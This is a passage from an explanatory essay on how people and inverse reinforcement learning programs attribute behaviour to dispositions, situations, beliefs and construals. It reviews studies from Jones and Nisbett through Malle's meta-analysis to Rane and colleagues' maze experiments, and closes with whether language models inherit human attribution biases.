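AVRIL's reward estimates stayed too close to the prior and carried far too little uncertainty. Acting on its average estimate was worse than acting at random. The causes were a poor approximation and a setting that was very hard to tune. AVRIL had not stopped early, so this is only indirect evidence about unfinished calculations. But it shows that a program with correct demonstrations and a correct model of the demonstrator can still reach a bad answer because of how it calculates.

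Krull's reversal has a closer counterpart. Suppose a program estimates, from one donation, both how generous the visitor is and how strongly the situation encouraged giving. It uses the same prior for both, starts both at 0, and searches for their most probable values by adjusting one and then the other. If it adjusts generosity first and stops after one round, it puts generosity at 0.40 and the situation at 0.33. If it adjusts the situation first, the two figures swap. If it continues until the numbers stop changing, both end at 0.34, whichever it adjusted first.

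## Whether actors and observers explain behaviour differently

In Krull's experiments, what people inferred first depended on whether they were curious about the person or the situation. An older hypothesis, proposed by Jones and Nisbett (1971) in *The actor and the observer*, is that people's explanations also depend on whose behaviour they are explaining. According to this actor–observer asymmetry, actors attribute their behaviour to the situation, while observers attribute it to the actor's dispositions. For example, a student who drops a course would blame the timetable, while classmates would decide that the student gives up easily.

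If the hypothesis were true, observers who overlook situations would have an easy remedy. They could ask the actor.

### Two proposed causes

Jones and Nisbett suggested that the asymmetry comes partly from what people know and partly from what they attend to. Actors know their own feelings, intentions and history, including the times they behaved differently, and observers usually don't. Actors also spend most of their time looking at their surroundings, while observers look at the actor.

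Nisbett and three colleagues published early support for the asymmetry in 1973. In one study, male students explained why they liked their girlfriends and why they had chosen their college majors, then answered the same questions about their best friends. They gave relatively more weight to their friends' character and needs than to their own. In another study, students described themselves and several other people by choosing between opposite traits or answering "depends on the situation". They gave that answer most often about themselves.

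A well-known experiment on attention, published in the same year, had pairs of students talk while observers watched (Storms, 1973, *Videotape and the attribution process*). McGraw Hill's *Activity 6.1 Differing Perspectives* describes the seating from a participant's point of view. You face another student, and a camera beside you films that student. An observer and a second camera are next to the other student, facing you. Afterwards, you and the observer both judge how much your behaviour was due to your personal characteristics and how much to the situation.

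Before explaining the behaviour, some actors watched a recording of themselves, and some observers watched a recording of what the actor had been looking at. Among the other participants, actors gave the situation more weight than observers did, but the difference reversed among those who watched these recordings, as the attention account predicts.

The result has not held up well. *Effects of Time and Perceptual Orientation on Actors' and Observers' Attributions*, a follow-up study, calls the experiment complex and some of its results equivocal. The follow-up used a simpler design, in which women performed a co-ordination task while others watched, and the initial difference between actors and observers went in the opposite direction. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) reports that later attempts to repeat the videotape effect failed.

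Bertram Malle's 2006 analysis of pooled published studies also counts against the information account, which holds that observers overlook situations because they know too little about the actor. If that were right, friends should show a smaller asymmetry than strangers, but they showed a larger one.

### What 173 studies add up to

Malle's meta-analysis covered 173 studies from 113 articles. It expressed each result as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

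The average asymmetry ranged from about −0.02 to 0.095, depending on the statistical method and the type of score. Even the top of that range is tiny. If scores are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.095 means that a randomly chosen observer gives a more dispositional explanation than a randomly chosen actor 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Studies that find no asymmetry are also less likely to be published, and after Malle corrected for this, the average fell to zero.

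Textbooks had described the asymmetry as firmly established. Malle and colleagues say this happened because psychologists kept citing a few favourable studies, including the two from 1973, and ignored many that found no asymmetry or found the reverse.

The average of zero seems to hide real effects that cancel out. For negative events, actors blamed the situation more than observers did. For positive events the asymmetry reversed, with actors taking more personal credit than observers gave them. A student might blame a failed exam on unfair questions but credit a pass to hard work. This looks more like self-flattery than a difference in what people know or see. A language model that explained its own acts by situations and other people's by dispositions, whatever the outcome, would therefore not be reproducing a general human habit.

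The predicted asymmetry also appeared when the events were hypothetical or when researchers portrayed the actor as highly unusual. Malle and colleagues suspect that these results are artefacts of the research methods. Telling observers that someone behaves very differently from other people gives them a reason to mention that person's character.

The most promising exception was a group of 20 studies in which people explained behaviour in their own words and researchers sorted the answers afterwards. Most of the studies had instead asked people to rate the importance of the person and the situation on scales. The 20 studies gave an average *d* of 0.32, rising to 0.42 in the ten that looked only at people who knew each other well. Letting people explain behaviour freely was therefore the best chance of finding the asymmetry, but when Malle and colleagues did this in a new series of studies,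 they found an average *d* of 0.03.

### Explaining an act and judging a person

Malle deliberately left most research on correspondence bias out of the meta-analysis, so these results are not evidence against that bias too. The supplement, *Candidate Articles Excluded from Meta-Analysis After Full Inspection*, lists 95 articles that looked relevant and the reason he rejected each one. Fifty-three had no real actor or no real observer. Another 22 contained no explanations in terms of person and situation, and nine asked participants to infer a trait, attitude or ability. The remaining 11 were mostly reviews or gave too little information.

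One of the nine is a 1998 article by Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett with "correspondence bias" in its title. Malle's note on it reads "attitude inference, not explanations". Another, from 2001, compared how actors and observers judged unfriendly behaviour under constraint, a subject very close to that of the Castro experiments.

Malle had good reason to separate the two kinds of question. Jones and Harris asked readers what the student thought of Castro, not why the student had written a pro-Castro essay. A reader could explain the essay with "because the exam question said so" and still put the student at 44 on the attitude scale.

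Researchers on the asymmetry had often confused describing a person's character with explaining what that person did. O'Connor (1984), in *Trait Ascription, Causal Attribution and the Actor-Observer Hypothesis*, set out to clear up this kind of confusion. It appears in one of the studies that Nisbett and colleagues published in 1973, where participants could answer "depends on the situation" about their own character. That answer doesn't explain anything they had done. Malle rejected a later article that used the same sort of answer.

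Adding the excluded articles would probably not have produced a substantial asymmetry. If the 113 included articles averaged 0.04 and the nine on traits, attitudes and abilities averaged as much as 0.5, a simple average of all 122 would be only 0.07.

Another reason the null result doesn't count against correspondence bias is that the meta-analysis measured only the difference between actors and observers. If both groups overestimated the role of dispositions equally, that difference would be zero, however large the error. Actors can make this error too, as the contestants in the quiz game did when they underrated themselves.

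### Reasons and background causes

Malle and colleagues think psychologists found no stable difference between actors and observers because they sorted explanations into the wrong categories. Older research would count both "because he broke the window" and "because it was so hot outside" as situational explanations for shouting at someone. But the person who shouted was thinking about the window and may not have been thinking about the heat.

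Their theory starts from the distinction people make between intentional and unintentional behaviour. People explain unintentional behaviour, such as bursting into tears, by its causes. They usually explain intentional behaviour by the actor's reasons, meaning the beliefs and wants the actor took into account when deciding. Sometimes they instead cite background causes of those reasons, such as personality, upbringing, culture or the heat. For example, "She didn't trust any of the candidates" is a reason for not voting, while "She is lazy" is a background cause, because she presumably didn't take her laziness into account when deciding.

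Malle and colleagues derived three predictions from this about how actors differ from observers. Actors should give more reasons and fewer background causes. When they give reasons, they should cite more beliefs and fewer wants. When they cite a belief, they should more often state it as a plain fact. An actor says "I turned on the sprinkler because the plants were dry", while an observer says "because she thought the plants were dry". The researchers call the words "she thought" a marker.

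They tested these predictions against the traditional ones in six studies. Trained coders classified every explanation under both theories, so both were tested on the same data. In the table, a positive *d* means the difference was in the direction the theory predicted.

| Who explained what | More reasons from actors | More beliefs from actors | Fewer markers from actors | More situations from actors | Fewer traits from actors |
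|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 139 students recalled behaviour they had tried to explain, their own and someone else's | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 221 students explained set types of behaviour, such as telling a lie or giving to charity | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 71 students gave explanations unprompted in conversation | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 398 students explained a surprising act of their own and a puzzling one of someone else's | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
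| 46 students explained their acts in a personal conflict, and strangers explained the same acts | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| 15 students explained acts from a personal story, and strangers explained the same acts | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.42 | −0.05 | −0.43 |
| Average including three further studies | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The first three columns are steady, with every figure positive, though the two smallest for markers were not statistically significant. The average of 0.69 for reasons means that a randomly chosen actor leans further towards reasons than a randomly chosen observer about 69% of the time. The last two columns look much more like noise. The only sizeable effect for situations appeared in the second study and in none of the others. Even in that study, it was absent for unintentional acts such as crying or missing an appointment, which the meta-analysis had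 suggested would favour the hypothesis because they were all negative. The results for traits ranged from strongly positive to clearly negative.

Those swings had misled the researchers too. Malle had published the theory and its three predictions in 1999. When he and Knobe developed them in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior 30 Years Later* (2002), early data led them to suspect that observers did cite more traits than actors did. They dropped this idea after further studies.

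Some caution is warranted because all nine studies come from one laboratory, which also devised the theory and the coding scheme, and all the participants were North American. In the first, third and fourth studies, actors and observers explained different acts, which might account for some of the difference between their explanations. This can't account for the difference in the last two studies, where strangers explained exactly the same acts as the actors.

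Malle and colleagues conclude that people are "not dispositionists but mentalists". People rarely mentioned traits, whether they were explaining their own behaviour or someone else's. Only 5% of all explanations cited a trait, while two thirds cited something in the actor's mind.

This is a fair description of how people explain things, but it weakens the case for correspondence bias less than it may appear to. The coders counted only personality traits, such as laziness, although attitudes are dispositions too. Someone who says that a student defended Castro "because he thinks Castro has been good for Cuba" has cited a belief, so under this scheme the mistake in the Castro experiments would appear as a wrong reason, not as a trait.

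### A want in place of a belief

Of the three differences, the one between beliefs and wants is closest to goal misattribution. Malle and colleagues describe the reasoning behind an intentional act roughly like this: she wanted to get into better shape, she believed that running would do it, so she went running. An observer who sees only the running can explain it by many different pairs of belief and want, and a mistake about the belief will force a mistake about the want.

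Suppose Anna carries an umbrella to work. This is worthwhile if the chance of rain multiplied by how much she would mind getting wet exceeds how much she minds carrying the umbrella. She has heard a forecast of 80%, so her choice shows that she minds getting wet more than 1.25 times as much as carrying the umbrella. An observer who thinks she expects a 10% chance of rain will conclude that she minds getting wet more than ten times as much as carrying it, and will wrongly attribute her choice to a strong dislike of getting wet instead of to the forecast. Programs that estimate only rewards can make the same error unless their designers also model what the actor believes.

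Several earlier examples fit this pattern. If asked why she took the ring road, the driver would say "High Street was shut", which is an unmarked belief, while the goal recogniser's answer amounts to "she wanted to get to the stadium". Anna would say there was no coffee, but the program that watched her inferred that she preferred tea.

The two studies in which strangers explained the actors' own behaviour show how people's answers differ. These are the average numbers of beliefs and wants that each group cited for each act:

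| | Beliefs | Wants | Beliefs as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal conflict: actors | 0.97 | 0.90 | 52% |
| Personal conflict: strangers | 0.54 | 1.05 | 34% |
| Personal story: actors | 1.53 | 0.39 | 80% |
| Personal story: strangers | 0.83 | 0.52 | 61% |

Strangers cited a little over half as many beliefs as actors did. They cited slightly more wants, but this increase was much smaller than the drop in beliefs, so observers seem mostly to leave beliefs out rather than replace them with wants.

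These counts also don't show that observers named the wrong wants. In one conflict, a woman had said "No, it was going to be two nights" about a stay at someone's house. The other party explained that the woman thought another night would be more convenient because she had plans with a friend on Saturday morning. A stranger who had heard only the recording said she was "just letting him know" that it would be two nights. The stranger probably named a real want, but one that adds little to a description of the act. To misattribute a goal, observers must also fill in what they don't know with a goal the actor didn't have. The studies show that observers are often in a position to make this mistake, but can't show how often they make it.

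Malle and colleagues think wants are easier to infer than beliefs because many wants follow from general social rules, and goals are often visible in how people move. Beliefs tend to depend on details that only the actor has noticed, such as Saturday's plans. If so, observers who know the actor better should find it easier to infer the actor's beliefs.

The evidence is mixed. In the study of surprising and puzzling acts, people who knew the actor well cited beliefs no more readily than people explaining a stranger's behaviour. A follow-up with 56 students and 506 acts found the same. But the participants in both studies chose which acts to explain, and they may have picked strangers' acts that made sense to them. The study of conflicts removed that choice, and the people who had been in conflict with the actor cited 0.98 beliefs and 0.60 wants per act, while strangers explaining the same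 acts cited 0.60 beliefs and 0.78 wants.

Motivation might matter as well. In the study of personal stories, the researchers told another group of strangers to make the actor look good. These strangers gave many more reasons, and the difference from ordinary actors shrank from 1.03 to about 0.20. But they added both beliefs and wants, so the balance between the two barely changed. Malle and colleagues infer that observers cite beliefs as readily as actors only if they know the actor's circumstances and also want to make the actor look good. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these two conditions together. The evidence for the role of knowledge is stronger, since the motives of the people in the conflict study are largely guesswork.

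The friendlier strangers' extra reasons may not have been accurate either. These strangers hedged 18 of their explanations with words like "maybe" and "I guess", and 13 of those 18 were reasons. Ordinary strangers hedged 11 explanations, of which 4 were reasons. An observer who tries harder to see the actor's side will give more reasons, but some will be made up.

The markers are more encouraging. An observer who says "she thought the plants were dry" separates the actor's beliefs from the facts, which a goal recogniser with one map for both cannot do. Being present seems to make observers less likely to use a marker. Observers who were present when a stranger acted omitted it as often as actors did, while those who had only heard about the act usually included it. Only 14 observers contributed to that comparison, so it is only suggestive.

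### Whether actors know why they acted

Actors cite more reasons and more beliefs than observers do, but they may be wrong about why they acted. Malle and colleagues coded what people said and had no independent record of why anyone acted. They leave open whether actors remember their reasons or construct explanations that make themselves look sensible. An earlier experiment of theirs gives some reason to suspect the latter. Actors ordinarily gave 0.8 beliefs and 0.5 wants per act, while those trying to appear rational gave 1.1 beliefs and 0.4 wants.

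A more radical doubt is that actors may be sincere and still not know why they acted as they did. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People sometimes fail to notice what influenced them, or notice it without realising that it had any influence.

In their most famous example, researchers posing as market researchers asked passers-by to judge four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by about four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, they gave all sorts of reasons but never mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied it had mattered when the researchers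 asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own judgments without looking inward. They ask themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgment, and they answer from a general theory. When people explain why they preferred a pair of stockings, they mention its quality rather than its position because only quality seems a plausible reason. On this view, actors explain themselves much as an observer would, so asking them adds less than one might hope.

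Even so, Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their own behaviour accurately when the real cause was both easy to notice and plausible. For example, a driver who turns back at a barrier across High Street can surely say why she took another road.

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson's stronger claims soon complained that the pair had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of one supporting experiment also found that participants did have some access to the causes of their judgments. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

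A shopper who says "these felt better made" may be reporting a genuine belief, and may have chosen the stockings because of it. The stockings' position could have produced that belief without the shopper ever considering position. The shopper would then be right about the reason for the choice but wrong to deny its background cause. Or the shopper may have picked a pair first and thought of its quality only when the researcher asked. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because it shows what influenced the group's choices, not what any one shopper was thinking.

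Actors' accounts are therefore useful evidence of what the actor was trying to do, which options they considered and what obstacles got in the way, but poor evidence of how strongly a pressure acted on them. A museum visitor who gave money while the guide watched may sincerely say they gave out of love for the museum, and a program that treated this as true would learn to ignore the guide. Measuring the guide's effect requires comparing visitors the guide watches with visitors the guide does not watch, preferably assigned at random.

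The peanut shopper can say that she wanted peanuts and took the pack she saw, but she can't say that she overlooked a better one, so someone still has to check the shelf.

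## Situations as the actor understood them

Checking the shelf shows which packs the shopper could have taken, but not which ones she saw. This difference matters whenever a situation's effect on behaviour depends on how the actor understands it. A debater who misheard the coach and thinks the choice of side was open feels no pressure, even if the coach assigned the side.

A construal is the situation as the actor understands it. Orders, crowds and threats work by changing what people believe and want, so an observer has to know what the actor thought was going on. Gilbert and Malone call this the construal problem.

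Gilbert and Malone imagine a senator who speaks in favour of abortion rights to a local chapter of the National Organization for Women. Most politicians would say the same to that audience, so we learn little about her from the speech. But suppose she mistakenly believes she is addressing a convention of Catholic priests. She is then defending abortion rights to people she expects to be hostile, which is good evidence that she means it.

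In the museum equation, let *d* be the senator's support for abortion rights compared with other senators, and let *s* be 3 for a friendly audience and −3 for a hostile one. An observer who uses the real audience puts *d* at 0.06, or about average. An observer who uses the audience the senator thinks she has puts it at 0.86. The first observer infers too little about her convictions, which is the opposite of correspondence bias. If she had mistaken priests for supporters, the same observer would have inferred too much.

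### Assuming a shared view

People often assume that an actor sees the situation as they do. Gilbert and Malone call this the egocentric assumption and trace it partly to the difficulty of setting aside what one knows. In a 1994 study by Boaz Keysar, participants learned that Linda had disliked a restaurant that Ely recommended. They then read her note to him, which called the restaurant "marvelous, just marvelous". They reasonably took the note as sarcastic, but they also expected Ely to take it that way, although he did not know that she had disliked the meal.

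Keysar's participants predicted how someone would read a note, not why someone acted, so the study is only indirect evidence about attribution. But attribution also requires the skill the study tested. Gilbert and Malone give the example of a juror judging a homeowner who shot Santa Claus after mistaking him for an armed intruder. The juror knows who the visitor was and has to imagine how frightening he would have looked to someone who didn't.

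The egocentric assumption also has a philosophical source, which Gilbert and Malone call naive realism. People tend to think of their eyes as cameras that record what is there, so they expect anyone else with working eyes to have seen the same thing. There seems to them to be only one way the scene could have looked, so they have no reason to try to set their own view aside, as a juror might try to forget about Santa despite finding it hard.

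### Programs that assume the actor knew

Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes the egocentric assumption that the actor understands the situation as the observer does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who is standing in a bicycle lane without realising it. A program that assumes the pedestrian knows about the lane may conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

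The assumption enters through the dynamics, written T, which specify what each action leads to in each state of the world. The standard program calculates

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × Π P(action | state, R, T)

where R is a possible reward function and Π multiplies the probabilities of all the observed actions. The program therefore asks how likely each action would be from someone who wanted R and knew exactly what every action would do. Economists make the same assumption under the name of rational expectations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a strong assumption that helps researchers to work out preferences from choices.

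Rane and colleagues replace the true dynamics with T̃, the dynamics as the actor construes them, and treat T̃ as something else to infer:

P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(R, T̃) × Π P(action | state, R, T̃)

The joint posterior gives a probability to every combination of a reward function and a construal. To infer what the actor wants, the program adds up, for each reward function, the probabilities of all the combinations that contain it.

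They also give a limit on how much harm the standard assumption can do. Suppose one program learns from the actor using the right construal and another learns using the true dynamics, and both then act in the real world. The difference in the true reward they earn obeys

difference ≤ [γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)²] × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. As γ approaches 1, the distant future matters more and the limit rises steeply, because a mistake can keep reducing reward for longer. |R|max is the size of the largest reward or penalty available. The last factor is the sum of the differences between the real and imagined probabilities of each result, for the action whose results the actor misjudges most. It is 0 if the actor has everything right and 2 if the actor is certain of something that never happens.

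This limit is too loose to be informative about large misunderstandings, although Rane and colleagues call it tight and take it to show that ignoring construals is risky. Someone who mistakes an open passage for a wall is certain of something false, so the last factor is 2. With γ at 0.9, the limit is then 180 times the largest reward. But discounted rewards can't add up to more than 10 times the largest reward, so the totals for two programs can't differ by more than 20 times that reward. The limit is informative only if the last factor is below about 0.22. The evidence that ignoring construals causes serious errors therefore has to come from examples.

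### The bakery in the courtyard

In Rane and colleagues' main example, Alice wants coffee and would much rather get it from a family bakery than from a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. Some of the buildings are unlocked and she could walk through them, but she doesn't know this, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows will infer that she prefers fast food.

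Rane and colleagues turned this into a set of mazes. Each maze contains a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blocks of blue squares. Dark blue squares are solid, but actors can walk through the light blue ones, called notches. Some simulated actors use the notches, while others treat every block as solid and walk round it.

In the difficult case, the actor prefers pink and doesn't notice the notches. In one of three mazes, the actor can reach the pink goal without using a notch, and goes there. In the other two, the pink goal seems to the actor to be walled in, so the actor settles for yellow. The program that inferred only rewards inferred with high confidence that the actor preferred yellow. The joint program correctly inferred a preference for pink, although the actor had gone there only once.

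A simplified calculation shows how it could do this. Suppose actors go to their preferred goal 90% of the time when both goals seem reachable, and always go to yellow when only yellow does. These are the chances of seeing one trip to pink and two to yellow, in the order described:

| | Prefers pink | Prefers yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the notches | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| Missed the notches | 90% | 10% |

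The reward-only program uses only the top row, where yellow is nine times as likely as pink, so it gives pink a probability of 10%. The joint program uses both rows and gives pink a probability of 83% if it starts with even odds on whether the actor noticed the notches. Rane and colleagues' program also used the actor's exact route as evidence, since someone who takes the long way around a block with a passage through it has probably missed the passage.

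Most of the evidence for Alice's preference comes from her single trip to pink. From her one visit to the fast-food restaurant alone, the joint program would give the bakery a probability of only 37%, which is better than the reward-only program's 10% but still below 50%. If Alice thought that only one place was open to her, her visit there doesn't show which she prefers. The program can recover her preference only if it has data on at least one choice she made when both places seemed reachable to her, just as Anna's preference for coffee showed only on the morning when she had both drinks.

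### What people inferred from the same routes

Rane and colleagues showed the mazes to 100 people, who watched replays of each actor's routes. After each set they answered true or false to two questions: whether the actor had realised that it was possible to walk through notches, and whether the actor preferred pink to yellow. These are the shares who judged the preference correctly:

| Actor | Correct about the preference |
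|---|---|
| Noticed the notches, preferred pink | 99% |
| Noticed the notches, preferred yellow | 98% |
| Missed the notches, preferred yellow | 98% |
| Missed the notches, preferred pink | 70% |

The bottom row matters most, because there the reward-only program gave the wrong answer with high confidence. Most people got it right, as did the joint program. Across the four cases, people's judgments of preference had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint program's and 0.76 with the reward-only program's, but with so few cases the difference is weak evidence. The reward-only program can't be used to judge whether the actor noticed the notches, because it is built on the assumption that the actor did.

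The 70% may overstate how many people worked out the answer, since a guess had a 50% chance of being right. If everyone who didn't know guessed, about 40 people knew and 60 guessed.

The participants also had a lot of help. They read in the instructions that notches were hard to see, that the actors might not be paying attention to them, and that each actor would always choose the preferred colour if it seemed accessible. The question about notches was a further reminder. So the experiment shows that people can allow for an actor's construal when someone points out that it might differ from their own, but not that they do so unprompted, which is what the egocentric assumption is about.

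### Earlier models of beliefs and desires

Programs that infer beliefs and desires together are older than Rane and colleagues' work. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people understand actions by inverse planning. On this theory, an observer has a mental model of how a rational person turns goals into actions, and runs it backwards from the actions to the goals. By 2017 Baker and other colleagues had extended the approach to infer what the actor believes and perceives as well. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) and Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, both write out versions of the calculation. Leaving out the way beliefs change over time, it amounts to

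P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief | what the actor could see) × P(actions | goal, belief)

The last term depends on what the actor believes about the world, not on how the world is. People tend to leave beliefs out when they explain a stranger's behaviour, but this formula requires them.

*Grounding Language about Belief* then reverses the egocentric assumption. For simplicity, it assumes that the actor knows everything about the world and the observer may not, so the observer can learn about the world from what the actor does. This would help with the driver who took the ring road because High Street was shut. Suppose the goal recogniser starts with a 10% probability that High Street is shut, and assumes that the driver knows either way. Seeing the car on the ring road raises that probability to 17%, and the probability that the driver is going to the hospital is now 19%, up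 from 12%. The assumption would mislead the program about Alice, who lacked information the program had.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added human weaknesses to what a program infers about a person. In one example, a person takes a roundabout route and ends up at a vegetarian café. They may have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct route, or may simply have wandered. They may also have set out for a noodle shop, not knowing it was closed, and gone to the café as a second choice. The program's inferences about belief and desire are therefore linked. The route suggests a strong liking for noodles if the person thought the noodle shop was open, but is no evidence about noodles if they knew it was closed.

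In another example, the person goes to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because someone who passes a doughnut shop may give in to temptation. As in Rane and colleagues' mazes, the inferred favourite is the place the person visited less. But 0.59 is only slightly above even, which seems about right for three trips with several possible explanations.

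In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied people who misunderstand how a machine responds to its controls. Inferring a person's beliefs and rewards at once usually proved too difficult, so they first inferred people's beliefs about the controls from tasks with known rewards. They then used those beliefs to infer what people wanted in new tasks. In a simulated gridworld, this worked much better than estimating both at once.

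Even when the rewards are known, many beliefs can explain the same actions. If a player has one known target, the program can explain any action by supposing the player thinks every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem by using several tasks with different targets, since no such belief would explain the player's behaviour in all of them. They also tried assuming that the player's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

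Twelve people played Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues later used, with and without help from a program that inferred how they thought the game worked. The players behaved as though gravity were weaker than it is, and the program inferred that they were imagining a slower game. It then adjusted their commands so that the spacecraft did what they seemed to expect. With this help, they landed more often and crashed less, and their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This suggests that the program's inferences about the players' beliefs were at least partly right, but the help also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft might well be easier to land whatever the player believes.

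### Drivers who ignore ice and walkers who think shops are shut

Mark Ho, who worked with Rane on the mazes, has since helped develop a method for inferring what drivers fail to notice. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers on a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. Each driver considers only some of these objects when planning a route. Drivers are more likely to consider an object if doing so improves the route, but they can also habitually notice or ignore certain kinds of object.

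Banerjee and colleagues then asked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could describe a driver who tends to ignore ice. They gave it the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones, as if the driver enjoyed it, and adjust how random and how patient the driver was. It still couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The simulated driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, whereas the best imitation mostly crossed only one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal. So a program that mistakes inattention for desire can predict behaviour poorly as well as misidentify what the driver wants.

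Banerjee and colleagues' own method recovered the drivers' habits of ignoring ice and cones well, but did worse with parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers usually take the relevant ones into account whatever their habits, which leaves little evidence of the habit. As a result, the habits that could do the most damage are the hardest to detect. The method also worked in ten traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings of real roads, using about 12 minutes of driving for each driver. The drivers were still simulated, and the program was given their rewards. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

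*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to infer both the preferences and the beliefs of simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians walked through an area with 24 places to visit. Every place was open, but most pedestrians wrongly believed that three to five of them were closed. The network learned from examples labelled with each pedestrian's actual preferences and beliefs, then had to infer them from new walks without labels.

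The network looks for places that a pedestrian normally visits but has avoided recently, which may mean the pedestrian thinks they have closed. This inference is sensible in the simulation, where preferences never change, but a real person might just have got bored of the place.

Even with labelled examples, the network was poor at finding false beliefs. It scored 33.3% on F1, which combines the share of false beliefs it found with the share of its reports that were correct. If a pedestrian wrongly believes that four of the 24 places are closed, a program that marked every place as closed would score about 29%. A version of the network that did not infer beliefs predicted where pedestrians were going about as well. A program can therefore predict behaviour accurately without correctly inferring what the actor believes.

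A pedestrian's beliefs in this simulation stay fixed, as do a driver's beliefs about the road during a trip, but real people learn new things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* similarly criticizes the earlier work by Evans and Reddy for assuming that people's way of acting doesn't change.

### What the joint model costs

A program that allows for construals must consider many more possibilities. In Doering and colleagues' simulation, a pedestrian may think that each of 24 places is open or closed, which gives nearly 17 million (2²⁴) possible sets of beliefs. Fukuchi and colleagues placed two apples and two pears on a grid of 175 squares, and the actor might believe the fruit to be in any of about 227 million arrangements. Designers usually rule most possibilities out. Rane and colleagues assumed that an actor either understands notches or doesn't. In a traffic scene with 15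 other vehicles, a driver could be paying attention to any of 32,768 combinations of them, but Banerjee and colleagues considered only the 15 in which the driver attends to a single vehicle.

*Who Knows What* (2026) describes recent attempts to reduce this work, including a system that selects which beliefs and goals are relevant to a question, so designers don't have to list them by hand. But the system still can't infer a construal that it leaves out.

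More possibilities also mean more explanations that fit the same behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, no number of choices is enough to determine what someone wants, what they believe and how patient they are without outside information or assumptions. In one case they describe, researchers worked out what professional tennis players believe about the effects of serving in different directions by reasonably assuming that the players wanted to win and by restricting the form the beliefs could take.

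An actor's uncertainty can help an observer who knows about it. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that preferences can be easier to identify when people decide without being sure of the facts. Suppose Anna takes her umbrella whenever the forecast gives at least a 20% chance of rain, and otherwise leaves it at home. She must mind getting wet about five times as much as she minds carrying the umbrella. If every forecast were 0% or 100%, her choices would show only that she would rather carry an umbrella than get wet. To work out the figure of five, an observer must know which forecast she heard each time.

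When the facts about what the actor knew are missing, the program has to fall back on its prior, and the answer can depend heavily on it. In the simplified maze calculation, the program gave even odds that the actor had missed the notches. Other starting points lead to very different conclusions from the same three trips:

| Prior probability that the actor missed the notches | Probability that the actor prefers pink |
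|---|---|
| 0% (the reward-only program) | 10% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 83% |

Psychology may be able to supply better priors. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho and colleagues proposed that people include a detail in their picture of a task if it improves their plan enough to be worth the mental effort. Their theory predicted which obstacles in a maze people were aware of and could remember afterwards. Rane's and Banerjee's models build on this idea. But a theory of which obstacles people think about can't be used to work out whether Alice has ever heard that the buildings are unlocked.

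Assuming too much ignorance is also a mistake. Some actors notice every notch and prefer yellow, but go to pink once on a whim. A program that starts with even odds would assign an 83% probability to such an actor preferring pink, and might take them there against their wishes.

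## Language models as observers

The programs described so far get their assumptions about the actor from a choice rule written by designers or from examples that designers have labelled. A language model learns mostly from text, and in much of that text people explain what other people did. If its input says only that a driver took the ring road, the model can go wrong because, like the goal recogniser, it has no information about the closure of High Street. It may also have learned to explain acts by the actor's character, and do so even when the input describes the situation in full.

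### What a model could inherit

*Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) suggests that models trained on human writing "may implicitly mimic" the way people attribute behaviour. It reports attribution biases in three open models (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma) when they classified social media messages. Telling the models the user's goal and the message's context reduced the bias.

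A language model that copied the readers of the Castro essays would show correspondence bias. If it copied how people explain their own behavior and other people's, it should show no general actor–observer asymmetry, because the average asymmetry in people is close to zero. But the training text also includes textbooks that present the asymmetry as an established fact, so a model could learn an asymmetry that people don't generally show.

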